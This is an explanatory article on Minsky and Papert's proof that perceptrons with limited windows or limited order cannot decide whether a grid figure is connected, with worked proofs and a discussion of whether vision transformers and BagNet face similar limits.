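# Minsky and Papert's connectedness theorem, and whether vision transformers face a similar limit

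## What is a connected figure, and what machines are being compared?

A figure is connected if it is all in one piece. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron, an early kind of pattern-recognising machine, cannot in general decide whether a figure is connected. They published the result in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) and developed it in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The perceptron is an ancestor of today's neural networks, including the vision transformer, an image-processing design from 2020. Whether vision transformers face a similar limit depends on how figures and perceptrons are defined, and on whether the question is what a network can compute or what it learns to compute.

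### Figures on a grid

Minsky and Papert divide the plane into a grid of squares and treat each square as a single point. A figure is a set of black squares. Two squares are adjacent if they share an edge; touching at a corner is not enough. A figure is connected if you can get from any of its squares to any other by moving through adjacent black squares. The letter O is connected, but a lower-case i is not, because its dot is separate.

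The question "Is this figure connected?" has a yes-or-no answer for every figure. Minsky and Papert call such a question a predicate and write it as ψ(X), which is 1 if the answer for figure X is yes and 0 if it is no. Other predicates are "Is the figure convex?" and parity, which is 1 when the number of black squares is odd.

Connectedness is hard to detect because a connected figure and a disconnected one can have all the same small parts. The first drawing below is a single closed line that traces the outline of a U. The second is two separate square outlines.

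```
####...####        ######..######
#..#...#..#        #....#..#....#
#..#...#..#        #....#..#....#
#..#####..#        #....#..#....#
#.........#        #....#..#....#
#.........#        ######..######
#.........#
###########
```

Each drawing has 40 black squares and eight corners, two in each of the four orientations, and both have the same total length of horizontal line and of vertical line. If you slide a three-by-three window over every position in each drawing, the same views appear the same number of times, so a tally of the views cannot tell the two figures apart. With longer sides, the same is true for a larger window. This pair alone does not prove anything about perceptrons, because a perceptron can give the same view a different weight in different places. Minsky and Papert needed a further argument to deal with that.

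Some properties of a whole shape can be determined by checking small pieces of it separately. *Perceptrons* uses convexity as its standing contrast with connectedness. A figure fails to be convex exactly when a white point lies on the straight line between two of its black points. One can check every three points on a line separately, in any order or all at once, and the figure is convex if no check fails. Each check involves only three points, however large the figure is. The theorem shows that connectedness cannot be reduced to small checks in a similar way.

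### The perceptron as Minsky and Papert defined it

A perceptron in their sense works in two stages. In the first it computes a collection of features φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ. Each feature is itself a simple predicate, such as "this square is black" or "these two squares are both black", with the value 1 or 0. In the second stage the machine multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight, adds up the products, and compares the total with another fixed number, the threshold θ:

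ψ(X) = 1 exactly when a₁φ₁(X) + a₂φ₂(X) + … + aₙφₙ(X) > θ

Features with positive weights count as evidence for yes, and those with negative weights count as evidence for no. The features do not influence one another, so a machine can compute them all in parallel.

Minsky and Papert illustrate the formula with a seesaw. It has seven equally spaced places, numbered 1 to 7, with the pivot under place 4 and pebbles on some of the places. The i-th feature is 1 if there is a pebble at place i, its weight is i − 4, and the threshold is 0. The sum is the turning force about the pivot, and the perceptron outputs yes exactly when the seesaw tips to the right.

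A less obvious case, from the 1967 paper, is the predicate "the figure has exactly M black squares". It can be computed with one feature for each square, with weight 2M − 1, and one for each pair of squares, with weight −2, where the pair feature is 1 if both squares are black. A figure with m black squares has m(m − 1)/2 black pairs, so the weighted sum is (2M − 1)m − m(m − 1) = M² − (m − M)², which reaches M² only when m = M. A single weighted vote can thus test for an exact number of black squares, provided that some features depend on two squares at a time.

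The support of a feature is the smallest set of squares that determines its value, so changing squares outside the support never changes the feature. Without some limit on supports, the definition would be trivial, since one of the features could be the predicate in question and the weighted sum would be unnecessary. Minsky and Papert therefore study two restrictions on supports.

- In a diameter-limited perceptron, each support must fit inside a region of some fixed width. The features are like small windows on the image.
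- In an order-limited perceptron, each support may contain at most k squares, which may lie anywhere, even at opposite ends of the image. The smallest k with which a perceptron can compute a predicate is the order of that predicate.

The seesaw predicate has order 1, "exactly M black squares" has order 2, and convexity has order at most 3. On a large enough grid, perceptrons under either restriction cannot compute connectedness, though the proofs for the two restrictions are quite different.

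### How this differs from Rosenblatt's machine

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt coined the word "perceptron" and used it much more broadly. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), a perceptron is any network of sensory, association and response units whose connection strengths change with the network's past activity. It may have many layers, connections within a layer, and feedback from later layers to earlier ones. Rosenblatt described it as "first and foremost a brain model" and complained that the name tended to suggest a specific piece of hardware.

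The Mark I Perceptron, a physical machine built at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had 400 photocells, 512 association units and eight response units. According to the *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960), signals ran from the photocells to the association units through effectively random connections, and an association unit switched on only when the sum of its inputs exceeded a threshold. The machine learned by adjusting the value of the signal that each association unit sent to its response unit.

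This arrangement is closest to Minsky and Papert's definition. The association units correspond to the features, and the adjustable values to the weights. Minsky and Papert left out the further layers, the cross-connections and the feedback. But they allowed a feature to be any yes-or-no function of its support, whereas an association unit in the Mark I could only add up signals and apply a threshold.

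Minsky and Papert's theorem limits the support of each association unit, so it does not contradict one of Rosenblatt's. Rosenblatt proved that for every way of sorting the images on a retina of on-off sensors into two classes, some simple three-layer perceptron sorts them correctly. His construction uses one association unit for each possible image, wired to every sensor so that it responds only to that image, and gives it a weight of +1 or −1 according to the image's class. Each unit therefore has the entire retina as its support. A retina of 400 sensors would also require 2⁴⁰⁰ units, a number of about 120 digits. Rosenblatt called the solution "uneconomical and of little practical interest".

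### What the learning rule guarantees

Rosenblatt's perceptron convergence theorem concerns training, in which the features stay fixed and the machine receives examples one after another, each with its correct answer. The weights change only when the machine answers wrongly. If it wrongly outputs no, the rule adds the value of each feature to that feature's weight; if it wrongly outputs yes, the rule subtracts it. If some setting of the weights answers every example correctly, the theorem guarantees that the rule reaches such a setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights, provided that every example keeps coming up. Novikoff (1963) gave a short proof in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, and Liu (2023) restates it with an explicit bound in *Reading Perceptrons*. Each example is treated as a vector of its feature values, and the threshold as one more weight.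 Let r be the length of the longest example vector, and let γ be the margin by which the best weights of length 1 get every example right. Starting from zero, each correction moves the weights at least γ in the direction of those best weights, so after n corrections their length is at least nγ. Each correction also adds at most r² to the square of their length, because the rule makes corrections only when the current weights are wrong, so their length is at most r√n. Therefore nγ is at most r√n, which means n is at most (r/γ)².

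The theorem applies only if suitable weights exist. In their 1967 paper, Minsky and Papert remarked that much was known about the perceptron's ability to learn whatever lay within its scope, but curiously little about the scope itself. Their impossibility result is about that scope. It shows that suitable weights do not exist, so no training method can find them.

Expressivity is the range of functions that a network of a given form and size can compute for some setting of its weights. Learnability is whether training from examples finds such a setting with a feasible amount of data and computation. By the convergence theorem, a perceptron with fixed features will eventually learn any function it can represent. Minsky and Papert objected that trying every possible setting in turn would also eventually succeed, so the real issue was speed. For parity on a grid of n squares, Liu derives a minimum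 of 2ⁿ/n steps.

Networks with several trainable layers have no such general guarantee. They are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. This method can stall far from a solution even when one exists. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes in steps, provides a small example. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, constructed a minimal network of a standard type, with 25 adjustable numbers, that computes one step perfectly. They then trained 64 networks of exactly this shape from random starting weights, with a million examples each. Three of them (about 4.7%) reached a solution. None of the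 minimal networks trained to predict two or more steps ahead did.

The networks could represent the function, but training almost never found it. Success also depended on details that have little to do with the game. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) notes that networks in the earlier experiments succeeded more than half the time once they were about three times as large as necessary, and finds that changing the non-linear function inside the network makes the rule much easier to learn. Failed training is therefore weak evidence that a network of that kind cannot compute a function. A proof that suitable weights exist is also weak evidence that training will find them.

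### The vision transformer

The transformer was first a network for text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it directly to images. After training on large amounts of data, the resulting vision transformer, or ViT, classified images as well as the best convolutional networks. Convolutional networks, then the dominant type, build up their analysis of an image from small local filters.

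1. **Patches.** The network cuts the image into small squares called patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives 196 of them.
2. **Embeddings.** It turns the pixel values of each patch into a list of numbers, a vector, by multiplying them by a matrix of trained weights. To this it adds a second trained vector that marks the patch's position, without which the network would have no record of where each patch lay. An additional vector, which belongs to no patch, joins the sequence to collect information for the final answer.
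3. **Attention.** Each vector now takes in information from all the others. From every vector the network computes a query, a key and a value, again by multiplying with trained matrices. To update patch i, it compares the query of i with the key of every patch j, converts the results into positive shares that add up to 1, and forms the average of the values in those shares. Several such comparisons, called heads, run side by side.
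4. **Feed-forward part.** A small network with one hidden layer then transforms each vector separately, with the same weights for every patch.
5. **Layers.** Attention and the feed-forward part together make up one layer, which adds its results to the vectors it received. The next layer has the same form and its own weights. The number of layers applied one after another is the depth of the network, commonly between 12 and 32.
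6. **Classification output.** After the last layer, the network takes the additional vector and computes a weighted sum of its entries for each possible answer. The answer with the highest sum wins.

For a yes-or-no question such as connectedness, the last of these steps amounts to a perceptron, a weighted sum of features followed by a threshold. A ViT differs in its features, which come from many successive layers and are learned along with the final weights. Their supports can include every patch, because a single attention step lets every vector depend on the whole image. The shares in that step also vary with the image, whereas a perceptron's weights are the same for every figure.

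A ViT therefore satisfies neither of the restrictions under which Minsky and Papert proved their theorems, so any limit on it would have to come from something else. Its expressivity could be limited by resources such as depth, width, numerical precision and input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers' abilities depend critically on all four. Learnability is much less well understood. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) points out that most theory has dealt with what transformers can encode in their weights and has left open how training would acquire it. Even for formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules and are much simpler than images, *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) says that the question of which ones a transformer can learn by gradient descent "remains wide open".

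## Why can a perceptron with small windows not decide connectedness?

The shorter of Minsky and Papert's two proofs deals with the diameter-limited perceptron, in which each feature depends only on a small window of the image. The proof uses four figures to show that such a perceptron cannot decide connectedness, however many features it has and whatever their weights.

### Four figures made of three bars

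Each figure has three long horizontal bars. At each end, an extra square joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. The first letter of each label below shows whether the left square joins the top (T) or bottom (B) bar, and the second letter shows the same for the right square.

```
TT                      TB
################        ################
#..............#        #...............
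################        ################
................        ...............#
################        ################

BT                      BB
################        ################
...............#        ................
################        ################
#...............        #..............#
################        ################
```

In TT, both joins link the top and middle bars into a closed ring. The bottom bar is separate, so the figure is disconnected. BB is disconnected too, because both joins link the middle and bottom bars and leave out the top one. In TB and BT, the joins link different pairs of bars, so a single path runs through all three and the figure is connected.

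Simple counts do not separate the connected figures from the disconnected ones, because all four figures have 50 black squares, four corners and two free line ends. But the weights may vary from place to place, so the proof has to cover every possible choice of weights.

### The proof

Take any diameter-limited perceptron and make the bars longer than its windows are wide. No feature then depends on squares from both ends of the figure. The weighted sum splits into three parts:

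- L, the contribution of the features whose support includes a square where the left join may lie;
- R, the same for the right join;
- M, the contribution of all the other features.

M is the same for all four figures, because they differ only at the joins. L has one value when the left join is at the top, L_T, and another when it is at the bottom, L_B. The position of the right join has no effect on it. R likewise has the values R_T and R_B. If the perceptron answers correctly on all four figures, these inequalities hold:

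- TT is disconnected: L_T + R_T + M ≤ θ
- BB is disconnected: L_B + R_B + M ≤ θ
- TB is connected: L_T + R_B + M > θ
- BT is connected: L_B + R_T + M > θ

Adding the first two inequalities gives L_T + L_B + R_T + R_B + 2M ≤ 2θ. Adding the last two gives the same sum on the left, but now it must be greater than 2θ. Both cannot be true, so no such perceptron exists.

Rojas's textbook *Neural Networks* (1996) presents the argument as a series of changes to one figure. For example, suppose the threshold is 10 and the sum for TT is 8, which correctly gives "disconnected". Moving the right join to the bottom produces TB, which is connected, so the sum must rise above 10, say to 11, an increase of 3. Moving the left join instead produces BT, which is also connected, so the sum must again rise above 10, say to 12, an increase of 4. When both joins move, the features at each end take the same values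 as they did in the single moves, so the sum rises by both 3 and 4, to 15. The perceptron therefore outputs "connected" for BB, which is wrong. If new weights lowered BB to 9 and kept TT at 8, those two sums would total 17. TB and BT would then also total 17, so at least one of them would fall below the threshold.

In this example the perceptron is right about three of the figures. It could also tell any two of them apart. For example, a small window over the right-hand end distinguishes TT from TB. The theorem shows only that no single set of weights works for the whole family. *Hiding Figures*, a 2026 blog post, shows how easy this is to miss. It describes asking the AI model Claude Fable 5 to draw two figures that no perceptron could distinguish. The first attempt, one spiral beside two interleaved spirals, failed because the figures had different numbers of line ends, which a perceptron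 can count. The second attempt used only closed loops, but a window at one fixed place still distinguished the two drawings, as some window will for any pair of different drawings.

### Exclusive-or at a distance

If 0 stands for a join at the top and 1 for a join at the bottom, the figure is connected exactly when the two digits differ, which is the exclusive-or function. A single threshold unit cannot compute this function from the two digits. Rojas lists the conditions that a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ would have to meet if it outputs yes when the weighted sum reaches θ: 0 < θ, w₁ ≥ θ, w₂ ≥ θ and w₁ + w₂ < θ. The first three imply that w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ, which contradicts the fourth.

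The three bars place the two digits at opposite ends of an image, too far apart for any one feature to depend on both. This would not be a problem if a feature could depend on one square from each end. Let x be 1 if the left join is at the top and 0 otherwise, and define y the same way for the right join. Then x + y − 2xy is greater than 0 exactly when the figure is connected. A perceptron whose features may combine distant squares can therefore classify all four figures correctly, so the order-limited case needs a different proof.

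### What the proof depends on

The argument does not require features to be 0 or 1. Each term in the sum can be any real number, computed from its window by any method. Rojas allows the features "unbounded computational power" and still reaches a contradiction.

The single threshold matters. Suppose each join at the bottom scores 1 and everything else scores 0. The totals are 0 for TT, 1 for TB and BT, and 2 for BB. A machine that accepted only a total of exactly 1 would classify all four figures correctly, but it would need two thresholds, and a perceptron has only one.

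It also matters that TT and BB each contain a ring, because small windows would be enough if there were no holes. Doroudi notes in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities* that Minsky and Papert were initially surprised to find that perceptrons can detect connectedness when the image is guaranteed to have no holes. By a formula that goes back to Euler, the number of black squares, minus the number of adjacent black pairs, plus the number of solid two-by-two blocks, equals the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. Each square, pair and block fits in a window two squares wide. If there are no holes, the result is the number of pieces, and one threshold separates one piece from several. The result is 50 − 49 = 1 for each of the three-bar figures, even though TT has two pieces and one hole while TB has one piece and no hole.

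Minsky and Papert note that their proof involves neither learning nor probability, only the geometry of the figures and the algebra of weighted sums. They also cautiously conclude that an animal must do more than sum the signals from its receptor cells to perceive connectedness, because, as far as anyone then knew, those cells all responded to limited regions.

### What small windows can and cannot recognise

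The 1967 paper by Minsky and Papert works through a range of other cases.

| Class of figures | Can a diameter-limited perceptron recognise it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The blank picture, or the all-black picture | Yes | One window with a square of the wrong colour rules the picture out |
| Area greater than a chosen number | Yes | Each black square adds 1 to the sum |
| Lines that do not intersect | Yes | An intersection fits inside one window |
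| A single triangle | Yes, but it also accepts the blank picture | The figure has fewer than four corners, and a heavy penalty excludes line ends and other irregularities |
| Rectangles | Yes, by the same method | The figure has fewer than five corners, all of them right angles |
| Squares only | No | The method for rectangles cannot be narrowed to equal sides |
| One exact figure in one exact position | Yes | Each window compares its own region with a template |
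| Exactly one black square, anywhere | No | See below |
| Area between two bounds | No | The same argument applies |
| Connectedness | No | The three-bar proof |

Most of the successes of perceptrons with small windows depend on a single window being able to prove that a figure is outside the class. For example, one black square proves that a picture is not blank, though a window of white squares is poor evidence that the whole picture is blank. If every figure outside a class has a flaw that one window can detect, a perceptron can give each flaw a large weight and reject any figure that contains one.

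Minsky and Papert call the case of the single black square the fundamental counterexample. A blank picture must give a sum no higher than the threshold, and one black square must raise the sum above it. A second black square, farther from the first than the width of any window, raises the sum by as much as it would on a blank picture, so the total is higher still and the perceptron accepts a figure it should reject. The formula in the previous section for "exactly M black squares" avoids this by subtracting 2 for every pair of black squares, including pairs at opposite ends of the image, which do not fit in a small window.

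### A modern machine with small windows

Some deep neural networks have the structure that the theorem shows cannot decide connectedness. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built one to make the network's decisions easier to explain. They replaced many of the three-by-three filters in ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with one-by-one filters, so that each final feature depended on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The resulting network, BagNet, scores every category from each patch, averages the scores over the image, and chooses the category with the highest average.

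Brendel and Bethge give an equation showing that when several changes to an image lie farther apart than the width of a patch, their combined effect on a category's score equals the sum of their separate effects. The three-bar proof relies on this additivity. A BagNet trained to sort images into "connected" and "disconnected" would decide by the difference between two averages, one for each category. That difference is also a sum of local terms, so with long enough bars the BagNet would misclassify at least one of the four figures, whatever its training data.

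BagNet is weaker than a diameter-limited perceptron because it applies the same weights to every patch, regardless of position. Its score therefore depends only on how many times each local view appears. If the shapes' sides are long enough, it must give the outline of a U the same score as the two square outlines from the previous section. Brendel and Bethge's example is a picture of five separate wheels, which would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

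BagNet nevertheless did well on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With 33-pixel patches from images of 224 by 224 pixels, its five highest-scoring categories included the correct one 87.6% of the time. With 17-pixel patches, they did so 80.5% of the time, about the level of AlexNet, a leading network of 2012. These results show how much of ImageNet a machine can solve without using the arrangement of parts. BagNet sometimes relied on evidence outside the object itself. It identified the tench, a fish often photographed as an angler's trophy, partly by fingers against a greenish background.

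Networks without this restriction sometimes behaved similarly. In VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, Brendel and Bethge found little interaction between parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart, though deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

### Pictures with the same pieces

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested which of 86 trained models use the arrangement of parts. The test had 72 pairs of pictures, and both pictures in a pair were made from the same 16 square pieces. An image generator produced the pieces so that they show one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in the other. There were nine possible animals, and a model scored on a pair only if it named both correctly, so guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs.

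| Model | ImageNet accuracy (first choice) | Anagram pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 41.4% | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 55.1% | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a ViT trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained to match images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |

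The BagNets stayed close to chance, getting between one and four of the 72 pairs right. The theorem did not guarantee this, because rearranging the pieces changes what lies along the seams between them, and a small patch can straddle a seam. Doshi and colleagues included the BagNets to check whether such clues were enough, and evidently they were not.

The two ViT-B/16 models are almost equally accurate on ImageNet and cut images into patches of the same size, but one solved more than three times as many anagrams as the other. Attention gives both models access to the whole image, so the difference probably comes from training. Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in DINOv2. When each patch in a middle layer could attend only to patches one or two steps away, the anagram score fell sharply. When they blocked those nearby patches instead, the score hardly changed. The ViT that solved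 fewer anagrams depended less on distant patches.

These results are good evidence that some vision transformers combine information from distant parts of an image, which a diameter-limited perceptron cannot do. They are much weaker evidence about connectedness. The anagram task is to identify one of nine familiar animals, and the approximate positions of a few parts may be enough for that. Doshi and colleagues also caution that their image generator may cover only some of the ways in which parts can be arranged. A test for connectedness has to work on figures of any shape, including ones unlike anything in the training data, and approximate positions are not enough. In the drawings above, TT and TB differ in the position of a single join, one square that determines whether the figure is connected.

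## Does the limit remain if each feature may look anywhere in the image?

The limit remains, but in a different form. A perceptron whose features each see only a small window can't classify all four three-bar figures correctly, but it can once a feature may combine a square at one end with a square at the other. Minsky and Papert proved that even when a feature's squares may lie anywhere, no fixed number of squares per feature is enough to compute connectedness, because at least one feature must depend on more and more squares as the grid grows.

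### Order

Let R be the grid and |R| the number of squares in it. As before, a predicate's order is the smallest k for which features with supports of at most k squares are enough to compute it. The definition doesn't limit the number of features or the size of the weights. No predicate has an order above |R|, because one feature that depends on the whole grid can be the predicate itself.

Several properties have a low order. "More than M black squares" has order 1, and convexity has order at most 3 because it can be checked three points at a time. Symmetry about a given line has order 2, because the perceptron can count the black squares whose mirror image is white and reject the figure if there are any. Four squares are enough for "the perimeter of a complete circle", since three points fix a circle and a fourth can reveal a gap. Minsky and Papert also found that the outline of a square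 has order 3, although comparing two sides might seem to require all four endpoints.

A perceptron of low order can still need a very large number of features. The order-4 test for circles needs roughly |R|⁴ features, which is 10¹⁶ on a 100 by 100 grid. One stray square can also reverse the test's answer.

### From one gap to many

*Perceptrons* opens with a simple version of the argument, for machines that accept a figure only if every one of their checks passes. Two long black bars with a white row of more than k squares between them form a disconnected figure, so at least one check must fail. That check depends on at most k squares, so it misses some square of the white row. Blackening that square connects the figure, but the check still fails because none of the squares it depends on have changed. Minsky and Papert conclude that, whatever k is, no set of checks on at most k squares each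 can decide connectedness by requiring every check to pass.

A weighted vote can handle this case. If each square of the white row has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 0, the sum exceeds the threshold when at least one square bridges the gap.

To defeat weighted votes, Minsky and Papert stack many such gaps. Rows 1, 3, 5 and so on are always black, and the gap rows between them may contain any pattern. The figure is connected exactly when every gap row has at least one black square. If there are m gap rows, a perceptron can test this by multiplying the numbers of black squares in them, because the product is greater than 0 only if no gap row is empty. Expanding the product gives terms that are each a feature combining m squares, one from each gap row, so order m is enough for these figures. The theorem shows that if the rows are long, no lower order is enough.

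### Two tools

The proof first replaces all features with a single simple kind, which Minsky and Papert call a mask. A mask is the predicate "all of these squares are black". Write x for a square, with x = 1 if it is black and 0 if it is white. A mask is then a product of such variables. Any feature with a support of k squares is a sum of masks on those same squares. For example, "exactly one of x, y and z is black" is

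x(1 − y)(1 − z) + y(1 − x)(1 − z) + z(1 − x)(1 − y) = x + y + z − 2(xy + xz + yz) + 3xyz

The left side has one term for each pattern that makes the feature true, and at most one of these terms can equal 1. The same method works for every feature. No product involves more than k squares, so replacing features with masks never raises the order. Minsky and Papert call the resulting formula the positive normal form.

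The second tool is the group invariance theorem, which applies when certain rearrangements of the squares never change the answer. The rearrangements must form a group, meaning that undoing one, or doing two in succession, gives another in the group. Suppose that a perceptron answers correctly. All the rearranged versions of a figure have the same correct answer, so either all of the perceptron's sums for them exceed θ or none does, and the average of the sums is on the same side of θ. This average is also a weighted sum of masks, in which any two masks that a rearrangement turns into each other have the same weight. So if any perceptron of order k computes the predicate, one with these equal weights does too.

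Suppose a predicate of order 1 gives the same answer wherever a figure lies, on a grid whose opposite edges join so that figures can slide freely. By the theorem, all single squares must then have equal weight, so the sum depends only on the figure's area. The only such predicates are "the area is greater than some number" and "the area is less than some number".

### Parity needs a feature that depends on every square

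Parity asks whether the number of black squares is odd. No rearrangement of the squares changes the answer, so all masks with the same number of squares can have the same weight. Let b₁ be the weight of each one-square mask, b₂ that of each two-square mask, and so on, with b₀ for a constant. A figure with t black squares satisfies t masks of one square, t(t − 1)/2 masks of two squares and, in general, "t choose j" masks of j squares. The sum is therefore

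P(t) = b₀ + b₁·t + b₂·t(t − 1)/2 + … + bₖ·(t choose k)

which is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. To compute parity, P(t) must be at or below the threshold for t = 0, above it for t = 1, at or below it for t = 2, and so on up to t = |R|. If some of the even totals equal the threshold, raise it very slightly so that they lie strictly below. P then crosses the threshold |R| times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given value at most k times, so k must be at least |R|. The order of parity is thus |R|, the highest that any predicate can have.

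On three squares, the weights 1, −2 and 4 give totals of 0, 1, 0 and 1 for 0, 1, 2 and 3 black squares. With more squares, the weights keep doubling and alternating in sign, so the next is −8.

No perceptron made of masks can avoid this growth. Scale the weights so that the total is at least 1 for odd figures and at most 0 for even ones. Solving the equation for P backwards gives

bⱼ = P(j) − j·P(j − 1) + (j choose 2)·P(j − 2) − … ± P(0)

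The odd totals enter with one sign and the even totals with the other, so all the contributions push bⱼ in the same direction. The coefficients of the odd totals add up to 2ʲ⁻¹, so the size of bⱼ is at least 2ʲ⁻¹. For an 8 by 8 grid, the mask that covers all 64 squares needs a weight of at least 2⁶³, or about nine quintillion. Each bⱼ is an average over masks of the same size, so if their weights are unequal, some are larger than that average. Minsky and Papert also show that a mask perceptron for parity needs every mask. If the mask on some set of squares A were missing, only masks smaller than A would matter for figures drawn inside A. Parity on A would then have an order below the number of squares in A, which is impossible.

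Minsky and Papert estimate that storing the weights takes |R|·2^|R| bits, twice as many as listing every figure with an even number of black squares. In a passage Liu quotes from their book, they argue that needing more memory than such a list "strains the idea that the machine is making some kind of abstraction".

Weights can also become extremely large when the order is low. Liu explains the book's method for recognising that a pattern on an infinite line is symmetric about its own centre. The pattern's endpoints are not given in advance, so the perceptron treats every pair of black squares as possible endpoints and tests the symmetry between them. The widest pair is the right one, and its weight must be large enough to outweigh all the narrower pairs inside it. Each feature combines only four squares, but the weights grow faster than exponentially with the width of the pattern.

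### The one-in-a-box theorem

The gap rows are an example of a more general predicate, which is true when each of m non-overlapping boxes of 4m² squares contains at least one black square. This predicate has order at least m, a result called the one-in-a-box theorem.

Moving black squares around within a box never changes the answer, so the averaged sum depends only on the number of black squares in each box, x₁, …, xₘ. If the order is k, the sum is a polynomial Q(x₁, …, xₘ) of degree at most k. Q must exceed θ exactly when every count is at least 1.

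Counting crossings requires a polynomial in one variable, which Minsky and Papert get by setting x₁ = (t − 1)², x₂ = (t − 3)², x₃ = (t − 5)² and so on, and letting t run from 0 to 2m. With two boxes, the counts are as follows.

| t | Black squares in box 1 | Black squares in box 2 | Is there one in every box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | No |
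| 4 | 9 | 1 | Yes |

At each odd t exactly one box is empty, and at each even t none is. The answer therefore changes 2m times, so the polynomial in t has degree at least 2m. But each count is quadratic in t, so the degree in t is at most twice the degree of Q. Hence k is at least m. The largest count in the substitution is (2m − 1)², so boxes of 4m² squares are big enough.

### Back to connectedness

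The gap rows now serve as the boxes. The grid needs 2m + 1 rows of 4m² squares, with m gap rows and m + 1 black rows. Suppose a perceptron of order k could decide connectedness for every figure. It would then do so for the figures whose odd rows are all black. Fixing those squares as black never adds to the support of any feature, so the order is still at most k. On these figures, connectedness is the one-in-a-box predicate, so k is at least m. The same argument works on a larger grid if all the extra squares are fixed as white.

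The grid has about 8m³ squares, so the order of connectedness grows at least as fast as half the cube root of |R|. With m = 10, for example, the grid has 21 rows of 400 squares, and any perceptron that computes connectedness on those 8,400 squares must have a feature that depends on at least ten of them.

The proof uses no winding shapes, and Minsky and Papert point out that it also covers the simpler question of whether a straight line can pass between the parts of a figure without touching it. The one-in-a-box theorem also explains a result in the book, which Liu reports, about recognising a figure in context. "The figure is a horizontal line across the grid" has order 2, but "the figure contains a horizontal line across the grid" has no bounded order. A grid contains no complete black row exactly when every row has at least one white square, which is one-in-a-box with the colours swapped.

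### A grid small enough to check by hand

The theorem requires very long rows, but the contradiction can appear with much shorter ones. Minsky and Papert consider three gap rows of only four squares each and ask whether order 2 is enough. In the drawings below, rows 2, 4 and 6 are the gap rows.

```
connected      disconnected

####           ####
####           ###.     gap row
####           ####
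#...           ###.     gap row
####           ####
#...           ....     gap row
####           ####
```

Swapping squares within a gap row, or swapping whole gap rows, does not change whether a figure in this family is connected. By the group invariance theorem, the sum then depends only on the number of black squares in the gap rows (N), the number of pairs of them in the same row (S), and the number of pairs in different rows (D).

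- In the connected figure the gap rows hold 4, 1 and 1 black squares. So N = 6, S = 6 + 0 + 0 = 6, and D = 4 + 4 + 1 = 9.
- In the disconnected figure they hold 3, 3 and 0. So N = 6, S = 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, and D = 9 + 0 + 0 = 9.

The three numbers are the same for both figures, so the averaged perceptron gives both the same answer. Therefore, no perceptron of order 2 can classify the whole family correctly.

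With gap rows three squares long, order 2 is enough. The online text of the 1967 paper gives the rule S + D − 2N > 4, but this cannot be right, because S + D is the total number of pairs and so depends only on N. The rule also rejects the connected figure with one black square in each gap row, for which the left side is −3. The rule 3D − 4S > 6 works, because its left side is at least 9 for every possible connected figure and at most 4 for every possible disconnected one.

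### Connectedness and parity

The cube root is only a lower bound, and a second approach improves it by using connectedness to compute parity. David Huffman suggested a drawing of an electrical network with n switches that is connected exactly when an even number of the switches are on. Each switch controls many squares, but a feature that depends on k squares depends on at most k switches. A perceptron of order k for connectedness would therefore give one of order k or less for parity on n switches. Minsky and Papert call the general principle the collapsing theorem. Parity on n switches is known to have order n, so k is at least n.

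Huffman's network has 2ⁿ⁻¹ branches, one for every setting with an even number of switches on. The number of squares |R| in the drawing therefore grows roughly as 2ⁿ. The result is only that the order of connectedness grows at least as fast as the logarithm of |R|, which is a weaker bound than the cube root of |R|.

A more compact drawing would have two wires that each switch either leaves in place or swaps. In a plane figure, however, two wires cannot cross without merging into one piece. On a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join, the wires can change places without touching. Minsky and Papert used this to draw figures that form one piece or two depending on the parity of the switches. These figures need only 12 squares per switch, so the order of connectedness on a torus is at least |R|/12. They found the same kind of growth in three dimensions, and concluded that the cube root was too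 low for the plane as well. In a note added while the paper was in press, they said they had shown that the order in the plane grows at least as fast as the square root of |R|.

The note does not include the proof, but an extension of the three-bar figures gives the same rate. The new figure is a tall stack of parallel wires. At the left edge, the first wire is joined to the second, the third to the fourth, and so on, and the same pairs of positions are joined at the right edge. Between the edges, each of n switches either keeps the wires straight or shifts the whole stack up by one position. Wires that leave at the top run into one border line, and wires that enter at the bottom start from another. After an even number of shifts, the pairs on the right match the pairs on the left, and the wires in the middle of the stack form separate rings. After an odd number, each pair on the right links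 wires from two different pairs on the left, so one path zigzags through the stack. The figure is connected exactly when the number of shifts is odd. The stack needs a height and a width proportional to n, so |R| grows as n² and the order is at least proportional to √|R|.

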